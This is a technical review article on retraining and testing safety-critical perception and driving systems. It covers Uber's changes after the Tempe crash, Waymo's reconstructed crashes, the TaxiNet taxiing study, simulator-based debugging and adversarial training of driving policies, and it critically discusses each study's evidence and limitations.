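Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training. After the crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator in the crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

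### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, after making changes in three areas.

Uber's corrected software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber phased out the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 to 0.35 seconds. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

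Uber confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, tested them for drugs at random and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing on safety grounds.

After the crash, Uber went back to putting two employees in each test car, which it had stopped doing about five months before the crash. They needed at least 30 hours of instruction before operating a test vehicle. Uber also set up a separate safety department under a newly hired specialist and made the safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the system.

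Most of the software changes are rules and limits that a programmer can write by hand. Whether Uber also retrained any learned part of the system is not public. Uber lowered the speed and added a second employee at the same time, so a clean record in Pittsburgh could not have shown how much the new software contributed.

### What the replay established

When investigators asked how the changes would have affected the crash, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from that night, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber said the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original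 impact and avoided the collision.

The replay shows that the car's sensors had captured enough information to recognise Herzberg in time, so the technical failure was in the software. The replay was also a necessary check, because a version that still failed to detect her would have been unfit for the road.

It tested only some of the corrections, however. With 4 seconds left, the car was still about 76 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 metres per second. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at a steady rate of

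20² / (2 × 76) ≈ 2.6 m/s²,

well below even the old limit. The new emergency-braking rules would have made little difference, because the car no longer got into an emergency.

It is also unclear which change made the software recognise her. The NTSB mainly describes changes to prediction and braking, and notes that the September version also contained "other changes". Uber would have had to rerun the crash with one change removed at a time to find out which mattered.

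The larger weakness is that Uber tested the correction on the crash that had prompted it. Its engineers had known for months which direction Herzberg came from and which errors the software had made. Keeping an object's earlier positions should help with many kinds of crossing, but showing that it does requires tests on scenarios that weren't used to develop the correction.

A replay also keeps everyone else's movements as they were recorded, whatever the car does. The real car did not slow down for Herzberg. Had it braked early, she might have stopped, hurried or turned back. The recorded sensor data also stop matching soon after the replayed car brakes, because it is no longer where the real car was at each moment. Photorealistic reconstructions can supply the views from its new positions. Neither problem affects the finding that the software recognised her at 88 metres, since the replayed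 car had not yet behaved differently. The claim that the collision would not have happened depends more on assumptions, although braking so early would have left a wide margin.

A replay of a few seconds doesn't show how software handles routine driving. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the new software had braked hard for people waiting on the kerb, it could still have passed the replay while exposing passengers to rear-end collisions on ordinary trips. This was a real possibility because Uber had removed a pause it had added to suppress false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance, so the software has to judge hazards much further ahead, with less information. Only regression tests at 45 mph could have shown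 whether false alarms increased at that speed.

Volvo's simulation for the investigation avoided some of these weaknesses. Volvo varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways and estimated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had built the braking system before the crash, so nobody could have tuned it to this case. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors in the simulation. The system also worked for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, and the car was still going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began, 1.4 seconds before impact.

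### Waymo's reconstructed crashes in Chandler

Three years after Herzberg's death, Waymo published a broader test using crashes that its cars had not caused. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a city near Tempe where Waymo ran driverless taxis. They used 72 of these and left out the rest for reasons such as missing records, speed limits above 45 mph and vehicles too unlike Waymo's own.

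An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move, such as running a red light, led to the crash. In 39, it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react to that move.

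Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it replaced a driver who had been speeding, it might reach the junction later than that driver did and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The simulated road user never braked or swerved, which made the test harder, since real drivers often try to avoid a crash. The team ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

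As the initiator, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%) and reduced the severity of another four (10%). The remaining three (8%), in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged. Among the crashes made less severe, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

The perfect score for initiators is less informative than the responder results, because a car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not cause the crashes that people cause by failing to do so. Nine of the responder simulations resembled the Tempe crash in that a pedestrian crossed the car's path without the right of way, and the software avoided a collision in all nine.

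Even so, Scanlon and colleagues were testing for human mistakes, and automated systems can make different ones. For example, software can discard a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassifies her as a bicycle, a mistake human drivers don't make. The simulated sensors performed at their typical level, so the test might not have included an unusual run of misclassifications. Police records seldom showed the surrounding traffic, so the simulated streets were emptier than the real ones. Like Uber's replay, the study did not measure routine driving. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the software by these crashes alone would risk overfitting its design to them, and Waymo also uses a larger collection of thousands of scenarios.

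The comparison also used drivers who had been in fatal crashes, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. A later study of the Chandler crashes by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with a model of an attentive human driver, which is a higher standard. In 16 dangerous encounters, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the modeled driver reduced it by 84%.

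### The end of Uber's programme

The 2018 and 2021 results are both for software that is now several generations old. Uber never drove its corrected software far enough on roads to show whether the correction prevented deaths, which would take more than 10 billion miles according to estimates cited in the 2021 Chandler study. In August 2019, Uber was still testing on its one-mile loop.

In December 2020, Uber sold its Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, a self-driving company that planned to automate trucks first (Aurora, 2020). Uber invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Uber now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars and has more than 30 partners in the field, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026).

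## An aircraft taxiing network retrained on simulated failures

A 2020 study of an aircraft taxiing system shows the effect of retraining more clearly than Uber's replay could, because the researchers varied the training data of one neural network and tested each version the same way. They searched a simulator for failures rather than starting from an accident, traced the causes of those failures, and compared several ways of retraining the network.

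TaxiNet is an experimental prototype that Boeing built for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway using a camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line). A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

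Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit for finding and repairing failures in systems that contain learned parts. Boeing supplied the network without saying which images it had used for training, so the testers on the team did not know where the gaps in its training data were. They later learned the training settings and trained their own copy, and the published numbers come from repeating the experiments on that copy.

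### The requirement and the search

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. With CTE standing for the size of the cross-track error in metres, the requirement is

□ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

where the box means "at every moment". In many tests the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the line and would have broken this rule immediately. For these tests, the researchers used a weaker requirement:

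◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds", so the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. All the success rates below refer to this weaker requirement.

VerifAI also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows how wide the margin was. A search program can use the score to move towards conditions in which the aircraft only just succeeded, which it could not do with only a pass or fail result.

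The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's movement. The researchers varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the amount of rain and the cloud conditions, from clear to stormy. The aircraft could start anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The researchers defined these ranges in Scenic, a programming language for describing a set of scenes and how likely each one is.

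Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

### Tracing the causes

Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness score against each variable. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and the crossing hid both the centre line and the edge markings in the images.

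Thick cloud made TaxiNet much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The researchers noticed that in clear weather the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Too much brightness could not explain the poor results on clear afternoons, because TaxiNet did very well at noon.

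To find the faulty component, Fremont and colleagues also reran the failures with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, changing nothing else. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was sound and the network was the right part to retrain.

### Broad and targeted training data

For their first correction, the researchers did not use what they had learned about the causes. They trained a new network on new images drawn from the same wide range of conditions as the tests, with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original. In one version they chose the conditions at random, and in another they used a Halton sequence, a list of points that covers a range more evenly than random draws.

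The second correction used data that targeted the failures. The 400-metre stretch around the runway crossing supplied 50% of the images, up from 20% in the broad data. The first 400 metres, where the retrained network also had trouble, supplied 35%, up from 20%. The other 1,200 metres of runway supplied 15%, down from 60%.

| Training data | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
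| New broad set, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New broad set, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set over-representing failures | 86% | 0.5% |

The network retrained on evenly spread images left the runway about one-fifteenth as often as the original. The new training sets were no larger than the old one, so the improvement came from what the images covered. The failures linked to clouds and time of day disappeared, although nobody had specifically targeted them.

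The two broad versions differ by only one percentage point in how often they met the requirement, which could easily be chance. Their rates of leaving the runway differ by much more, with about 156 departures in 4,000 runs (3.9%) for one and about 24 in 4,000 (0.6%) for the other. But Fremont and colleagues report only one network for each data set, and two networks trained on the same images can behave differently. Showing how much of the gain came from even spacing would require training several networks on each data set.

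The broad versions still failed at the runway crossing. The targeted version rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the line. It had the best overall score in the table but did worse than the broad versions on the rest of the runway, because the training set had a fixed size and each additional image of the crossing replaced an image from somewhere else.

These percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the runs. Aircraft do not normally start taxiing 8 metres from the line at an angle of 30 degrees, so the 86% success rate does not estimate how TaxiNet would perform at an airport. The new runs test TaxiNet on similar scenarios, all on one simulated runway. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

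A program can also identify which failures to target. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler tests a batch of conditions, raises the probability of sampling those that caused failures, and repeats the process. After about 1,200 runs on the randomly sampled broad version, it assigned about 79% of the probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. It found the crossing without anyone plotting the results, which would be more useful for a system with too many variables to inspect by eye.

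### Why adding failures did not help

The third strategy keeps the existing network and its data and adds examples of the failure, which is closest to what a developer would do after an accident. Fremont and colleagues took the broad network that had scored 82%, enlarged its data by 20% and trained it for another 20 passes. The score rose to 85% when the extra images came from the same broad range as before. It stayed at 82% when they came from the failure conditions that the sampler had found, and fell to 73% when they showed only the runway crossing.

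The researchers do not establish why, but the proportions suggest part of the answer. The crossing images came from a 200-metre stretch, a tenth of the runway. Adding them raised that stretch's share of the training data from about 10% to

(10 + 20) / 120 = 25%.

Training lowers the average error over the whole data set, so the crossing now counted two and a half times as much as before, but its share of the test runs stayed the same. The network had already done badly at the crossing, so most of the nine-point drop probably came from other parts of the runway. Keeping the old images in the training data, the usual defence against catastrophic forgetting, did not prevent the loss.

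The broad network failed in 18% of runs, but only about 10% of runs started at the crossing, so even a perfect repair there would have left at least 8% of all runs failing. Additional broad images could also help with the other failures, such as those in runs that began at a sharp angle or far from the line.

Some of the crossing images may also have been impossible to learn from, since an image that shows neither the centre line nor the edge markings may not contain enough information to locate the aircraft. A network trained on many such images might learn to rely on accidental details, such as a patch of grass beside the crossing, that mislead it elsewhere.

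Luo and colleagues found the opposite for hidden pedestrians, where concentrating new scenarios at the hardest levels worked better than spreading them evenly. But they measured success on hidden-pedestrian scenes, whereas Fremont and colleagues scored TaxiNet over the whole runway. Targeted data can be the better choice for improving performance on one kind of scene, even if it is the worse choice for overall performance. Fremont and colleagues also completed only one cycle of testing and retraining, and they suggest that more cycles, larger training sets or a more complex network might do better.

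### Grouping real errors by cause

Fremont and colleagues could trace TaxiNet's failures because the simulator recorded the time, weather and position for every run. Real photographs have no such record. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that finds simulator settings matching real photographs a network has misread.

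They tested it with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensors for car interiors. Two of the networks classified the direction of a driver's head, and a third located 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. Carmakers can use such networks to detect drowsiness.

SEDE works in four steps:

1. It calculates how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer on every misread photograph, and groups photographs with similar patterns, which are likely to share a cause.
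2. For each group, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates so far, looks for simulator settings that produce similar images. It collects varied images the network gets wrong and, for each one, a close neighbour the network gets right.
3. A rule-learning program compares the two kinds of image and writes a rule for the dangerous settings, for example that the head is turned more than 50 degrees to one side.
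4. The simulator generates new images that fit the rule, with the correct answers attached, and engineers retrain the network on them.

The near-identical pairs in the second step help the program find where answers change from correct to incorrect. Without them, it might pick up a coincidence, such as several of the misread faces having blue eyes.

Fahmy and colleagues tested 26 of the rules for identifying dangerous conditions, and for 25 of them the network was significantly less accurate on images that fitted the rule than on random simulator images. For one rule, its accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 87.0% on random images.

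The method works only for causes that the simulator can reproduce. The three networks' errors formed 31 groups, and the researchers had to drop five because the search found no suitable images. They suspect that jewellery, which their simulator could not draw, caused the errors in one of these five. The search is also slow, taking an average of 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

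### Mixing simulated and real images

Retraining on simulated images can teach the network the simulator's peculiarities, such as unusually regular faces. Fahmy and colleagues therefore advise keeping all or most of the real photographs from the original training data, and using at most about twice as many simulated images as real ones. They also suggest keeping about 5% of the old simulated images, which may show head positions that the photographs lack.

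Fahmy and colleagues exceeded that ratio in their own head-pose experiments. One network's retraining set had 476 photographs and 1,425 simulated images (1,075 old and 350 new), or about three simulated images for every photograph. The face-point network's set had 6,000 photographs and only 600 simulated images. The researchers did not compare different mixtures, so their advice is a rule of thumb that still needs testing.

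They also retrained each network with the same number of random simulated images to test whether choosing images by cause mattered. The table gives each version's average accuracy on real photographs.

| Network | Original | With random images | With SEDE images | SEDE gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face points | 80.06% | 77.41% | 86.14% | 6.07 |
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 56.15% | 4.50 |
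| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 69.68% | 18.65 |

Adding random images worsened both networks that used the simple simulator. SEDE improved all three networks, by far the most with the detailed simulator. This seems to contradict the TaxiNet result, in which adding broad images worked best. One difference is that TaxiNet's training and test images came from the same simulator, so the broad images closely resembled the test images. The random simulated faces differed from the test photographs and may seldom have shown the conditions that caused errors.

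The gains probably overstate what SEDE would achieve on new drivers. The misread photographs that guided the search came from the same test set that Fahmy and colleagues used to measure the improvement. They also retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on that set. The random-image networks also had three attempts, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of the gains. For head pose, all the test photographs showed one person. Held-out photographs of other people would have given a better estimate.

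### Making simulated images more realistic

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), members of the same research group, later addressed both the realism of the images and the weakness in the test in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A simulator laid out a street and marked which areas were cars, road or buildings. The generative network turned this layout into a realistic picture of a European street, and a search program looked for varied pictures on which the network under test made errors.

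That network labels every pixel in an image. The researchers scored it by how well the pixels it labelled as cars overlapped with the real cars, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They retrained the network on 2,975 real pictures and up to 900 generated ones, then tested it on real street photographs they had not used in the search. The median score rose from 0.82 to 0.90. It reached 0.86 with unprocessed simulator images and 0.84 with longer training on the original photographs alone.

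Realism mattered even more for a network that labels terrain on Mars. Its median score rose from 0.44 to 0.53 with realistic images. With unprocessed images it rose only to 0.46, slightly less than the 0.47 it reached through longer training on the old data. Although the median rose, the retrained network did worse on the terrain that had been easiest, and the score that the best quarter of images exceeded fell from 0.77 to 0.69.

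Simulators often cannot supply the correct labels for a task. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, found that a search for a network's errors can work without these labels by checking whether the network's outputs are consistent. If a program mirrors a picture of Mars, the network's labels should be mirrored too, and a mismatch suggests an error. Images found this way were as effective for retraining as those found by a search that used the correct labels.

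### Later work on taxiing

The TaxiNet and SEDE results are several years old, and later research on TaxiNet has found more causes of failure and put more effort into protecting the aircraft when the network is wrong. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traced failures to runway markings, positions near the runway's edge and the off-centre camera, which captures different views from matching positions left and right of the centreline.

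*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) maps the starting positions and headings from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft sometimes recovered from large errors by the network, but small errors elsewhere took it off the runway. Engineers who retrain only on the images with the largest errors could therefore miss the most dangerous errors. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) makes a similar argument about systems that help aircraft avoid each other, and proposes weighting training errors by the danger they create.

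Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the dangerous starting points to TaxiNet's original training data, repeating them to give them enough weight. Retraining shrank the set of dangerous starting points by 20% and cut the network's error on a runway at another airport by 10%. But the retrained network was worse in some places where the original had been safe, and it still failed where another runway merged from the right, a layout missing from the added images. The researchers compared it only with the original network, not with one retrained on the same number of extra ordinary images, so the improvement may have come partly from having more data. In the 2020 study, adding ordinary images had worked better than adding failures.

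They also tried leaving the network unchanged and adding a second one that recognised images likely to lead to failure. The aircraft slowed down slightly each time this monitor raised an alarm, and stopped if the alarms continued. Dangerous starting points fell from 25.75% of those considered to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. This is about twice the reduction from retraining, but the aircraft taxied more slowly and occasionally stopped unnecessarily. The monitor often missed failures caused by yellow lines, which had not appeared in its training images.

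A related approach corrects the network's estimates while the vehicle is moving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied it to simulated cars that use a camera to keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead. A program calculates which real situations could have produced the network's estimate, and the car acts as if it were in the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation, and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average.

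Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, point out that TaxiNet can estimate an aircraft's offset from a straight centre line but not its position on the airport. Their system compares the markings in view with a map and combines the results over time. In 60 simulated runs, its median sideways error was 0.07 metres, but nine runs ended with the estimated position at least 10 metres from the true one. Most of these failures occurred on long, straight taxiways with no useful markings in view, where more training images would not help the system determine how far along it was. Prince and colleagues used only simulated daytime images of one airport, and they consider tests with real cameras the most pressing next step.

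## Driving policies trained on simulated crashes and near misses

TaxiNet's network only estimated the aircraft's position, and a hand-written controller steered. Many experimental self-driving cars also learn how to choose their actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy drives by trial and error in a simulator, gaining points for progress along its route and losing them for collisions. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The policy needs frequent practice with dangerous situations to learn how to escape them, but they are rare in ordinary traffic.

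### Why crashes alone are poor training data

Crashes are rare relative to how much people drive. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that 1.26 people died on American roads in 2023 for every 100 million miles driven. Minor crashes are more common, but police reports miss 30 to 40% of them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that each dangerous event also depends on many variables, such as the speeds and positions of several vehicles. A small set of recorded crashes therefore covers very few of the possible combinations.

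Which events become crashes is also a matter of chance. A driver who follows the car ahead too closely avoids a crash on almost every trip. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, the outcome may depend on whether the driver brakes, swerves or freezes. A model trained on a few crashes can easily learn to treat their accidental details as causes, and it never learns that the same risky behaviour usually ends harmlessly.

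Some crashes are unavoidable for one of the vehicles involved, as when a speeding truck hits a car waiting at a red light. Reinforcement learning compares the results of different actions, so if every action ends in a collision and receives much the same penalty, the policy can't learn which to choose. The penalty may still discourage earlier actions, such as entering the junction, so training on many of these scenarios can make a policy too cautious.

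Li and colleagues express the problem of rarity through Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of observations can pin down an unknown quantity. Suppose a car crashes with probability p on each kilometre and drives n kilometres. In the textbook formula, the information about p is

I(p) = n / (p(1 − p))

and no unbiased estimate of p can have a variance below 1/I(p). For a small p, the standard error as a fraction of p is therefore at least about

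1 / √(np)

The product np is the expected number of crashes, so the precision depends on the number of crashes, not the number of uneventful kilometres. Liu's group studied a roundabout where drivers crashed 1.21 times per 10,000 kilometres (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). Recordings of 100,000 kilometres there would contain about 12 crashes and leave an error of about 29%. Cutting the error to 10% would take 100 crashes, or more than 800,000 kilometres of recordings.

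Fisher information also shows why near misses could help. Suppose a model estimates each scene's crash probability pᵢ from one feature xᵢ, such as the distance to the car ahead. In logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, the information about how strongly that feature affects the risk is

I = Σ xᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 0.000001 for a routine scene with a crash probability of one in a million, and 0.16 for a dangerous scene with a probability of 20%. If xᵢ is the same, the dangerous scene counts as much as about 160,000 routine ones, whether or not it ends in a crash. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to add near misses to the training data, choosing scenes whose estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold.

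This proposal is partly circular, because the model that needs better data is also used to identify the near misses. A model that underestimates the danger of parked vans will leave out the scenes that could correct it. A common alternative is time to collision, the time two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. But Li and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds are dangerous, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

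The calculation is also about estimating risk, which is only part of driving. A car may estimate the danger accurately and still choose wrongly between braking and swerving. Experiments with driving policies are needed to show whether training on dangerous scenes improves those decisions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training deliberately creates dangerous scenes using a driving policy and a simulated road user called the adversary, usually another car. In the simplest version, engineers hold the policy fixed and reward the adversary for colliding with the car the policy controls. They then hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to avoid those collisions. Once the adversary causes fewer collisions, they train it again and repeat the cycle.

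In mathematical form, the two sides push the same quantity in opposite directions:

max_θ min_ψ E[J(π_θ, φ_ψ)]

J is the driving score, π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and φ_ψ is a scenario produced by an adversary with weights ψ. E is the average over many scenarios. Training the adversary changes ψ to lower the score, and training the policy changes θ to raise it.

This formula does not require the adversary to behave like a real road user, so a policy could learn to avoid cars that swerve into it on purpose but learn little about drivers who misjudge a gap. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing adversaries whose movements resembled real crashes. They trained a network to represent driving behaviour on large driving logs, then refined it on a small set of crashes whose vehicle paths they had estimated from video. When they used this network to choose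 the adversary's path in two existing methods, the success rates of the trained policies rose by an average of 9.2% across seven test settings.

### CRASH on a two-lane highway

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024), an early example of the full loop, put one policy-driven car and one adversary on a simulated two-lane highway, starting in one of eight relative positions. Each received the other's exact position and speed, so the experiment tested the policy's decisions but not perception.

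Kulkarni and colleagues at first rewarded the adversary only for collisions. When the adversary always started behind the other car, it quickly learned to speed up and ram that car. It learned much more slowly when it started from all eight positions, because it seldom caused a collision by accident and so had few rewards to learn from. They then added smaller rewards for closing in on the other car. The resulting adversaries caused a collision in 97% of runs against a rule-based driver and in 90% against a learned policy.

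The researchers next ran five cycles of what they call safety hardening, in which they trained the adversary and then retrained the policy. They compared three ways of choosing the policy's opponents. In the first, each new policy practised only against the newest adversary. In the second, it faced every adversary trained so far with equal probability. In the third, it faced the more successful adversaries more often, with success measured by Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

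Every policy then drove 100 runs against each of the five adversaries produced by its own method. The table gives the average crash rates.

| Policy | Newest adversary only | All adversaries equally | Stronger adversaries more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| After cycle 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| After cycle 2 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| After cycle 3 | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| After cycle 4 | 66% | 33% | 48% |
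| After cycle 5 | 52% | 38% | 58% |

Kulkarni and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, from 64% to 38% in the middle column. That is a drop of 26 percentage points, or about 41% of the original rate. Most of the gain came in the first cycle, and the policy after the fourth cycle did better than the final policy.

When policies practised only against the newest adversary, the final policy crashed in 20% of runs against that adversary but in 58 to 62% of runs against the four earlier ones. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that new policies lose the ability to handle old adversaries. Bringing back the old adversaries reduced this problem, just as replaying old training data reduces catastrophic forgetting. Favouring strong adversaries did not lower the final crash rate, perhaps because the policy had too little practice against the others.

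The final policy in the middle column had trained against all five of the adversaries in its test, so the fall to 38% shows success only against adversaries it had already faced. A new adversary trained against that final policy might have found another weakness. The crash rates also don't measure how the policy drove when nobody was trying to hit it. The driving reward encouraged forward motion, but a policy can avoid some attacks by driving in ways that would be slow or awkward in ordinary traffic.

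Some of the remaining collisions may also have been unavoidable. Kulkarni and colleagues counted every collision as a failure by the policy, including any in which the adversary rammed the self-driving car. They want future versions to focus on crashes that are clearly that car's fault.

### Making the scenarios solvable

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tested whether policies learn more from crashes that someone could have avoided. They rebuilt 480 recordings of real traffic from the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator, using 382 for training and 98 for the final tests. Each recording lasts nine seconds, and the first second only supplies the vehicles' earlier movements. The policies learned from scratch, so the study compares training methods and does not show how to correct a finished system.

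The researchers trained policies in four main ways.

In the replay condition, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The policy therefore practised mostly in ordinary traffic.

With ordinary adversaries, a program altered the path of one nearby vehicle. It generated 32 paths and chose one by multiplying three probabilities: that a driver would take that path, that the policy's car would then follow a particular path, and that the two paths would lead to a collision. This favours paths that are both plausible and dangerous, but a plausible path can still leave the policy's car no way to avoid a crash.

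To make adversarial scenarios solvable, Mei and colleagues first ran the proposed scenarios with a rule-based expert driver that was given every other vehicle's exact future path. They called a scenario solvable if the expert had no collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then paired solvable paths with unsolvable ones and trained the program to prefer the solvable path in each pair, using direct preference optimization, a technique from work on language models. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1% of all paths. The average shortest time to collision hardly changed, at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios remained dangerous.

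The full method also chose which scenarios the policy should practise next. Mei and colleagues recorded how the policy steered and accelerated in 149 standard situations, a record they call its behavioural fingerprint. From this and the policy's planned actions in a scenario, a second network predicted its probability of success, p̂. The chance of choosing each scenario was proportional to

W = 1 − p̂

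A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20% therefore came up eight times as often as one with a predicted rate of 90%. The program updated its predictions every 25,000 steps over the million steps of training. In the other three conditions, it chose scenarios at random.

The table shows how the trained policies did on the 98 test recordings, first in ordinary traffic and then with an adversary.

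| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Ordinary adversaries | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable adversaries | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The full method cut crashes in ordinary traffic by about a quarter compared with ordinary adversaries. The policy also completed more of its route, so it did not avoid crashes merely by stopping, as Luo and colleagues' model did when they removed the scenes without a pedestrian. It also learned faster, bringing its crash rate below 16% in about 564,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for ordinary adversaries.

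The ± figures show how much the results varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Mei and colleagues say they did several runs, and the exact number affects how reliable the smaller differences are. If each method had five runs, the 1.2-point difference between ordinary and solvable adversaries in ordinary traffic would be smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 points and could easily be chance. The 4.2-point difference between ordinary adversaries and the full method would be about four times its standard error.

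The test set has only 98 recordings, so a difference of 4.2 points is about four recordings, and another set of 98 might have given a larger or smaller gap. Repeated training runs do not measure this uncertainty.

The evidence that solvability alone helps is therefore fairly weak in ordinary traffic and somewhat better in tests with an adversary, where the difference was 2.5 points. This may seem surprising if unsolvable scenarios are as damaging as the theory suggests, but only about 4% of the original paths were unsolvable. The policy probably met them more often than that because the program favoured the paths most likely to cause a collision.

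The choice of scenarios seems to have mattered more. Mei and colleagues also tried choosing them by a fixed measure of difficulty and by the policy's past results. The resulting policies crashed in 14.70% and 14.85% of the ordinary tests, almost the same as with random choice. Only choosing scenarios by predicting what the policy could currently handle brought a clear gain. The predictions were about 73% accurate overall, but among the tenth of cases that the network rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did fail.

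All the policies still drove poorly. A crash rate of 11.80% in eight-second clips amounts to more than one crash every two minutes of driving, although the recordings may contain more difficult moments than an average drive. A commercial robotaxi already handles most of the situations in which these policies failed, so the same method might improve it much less.

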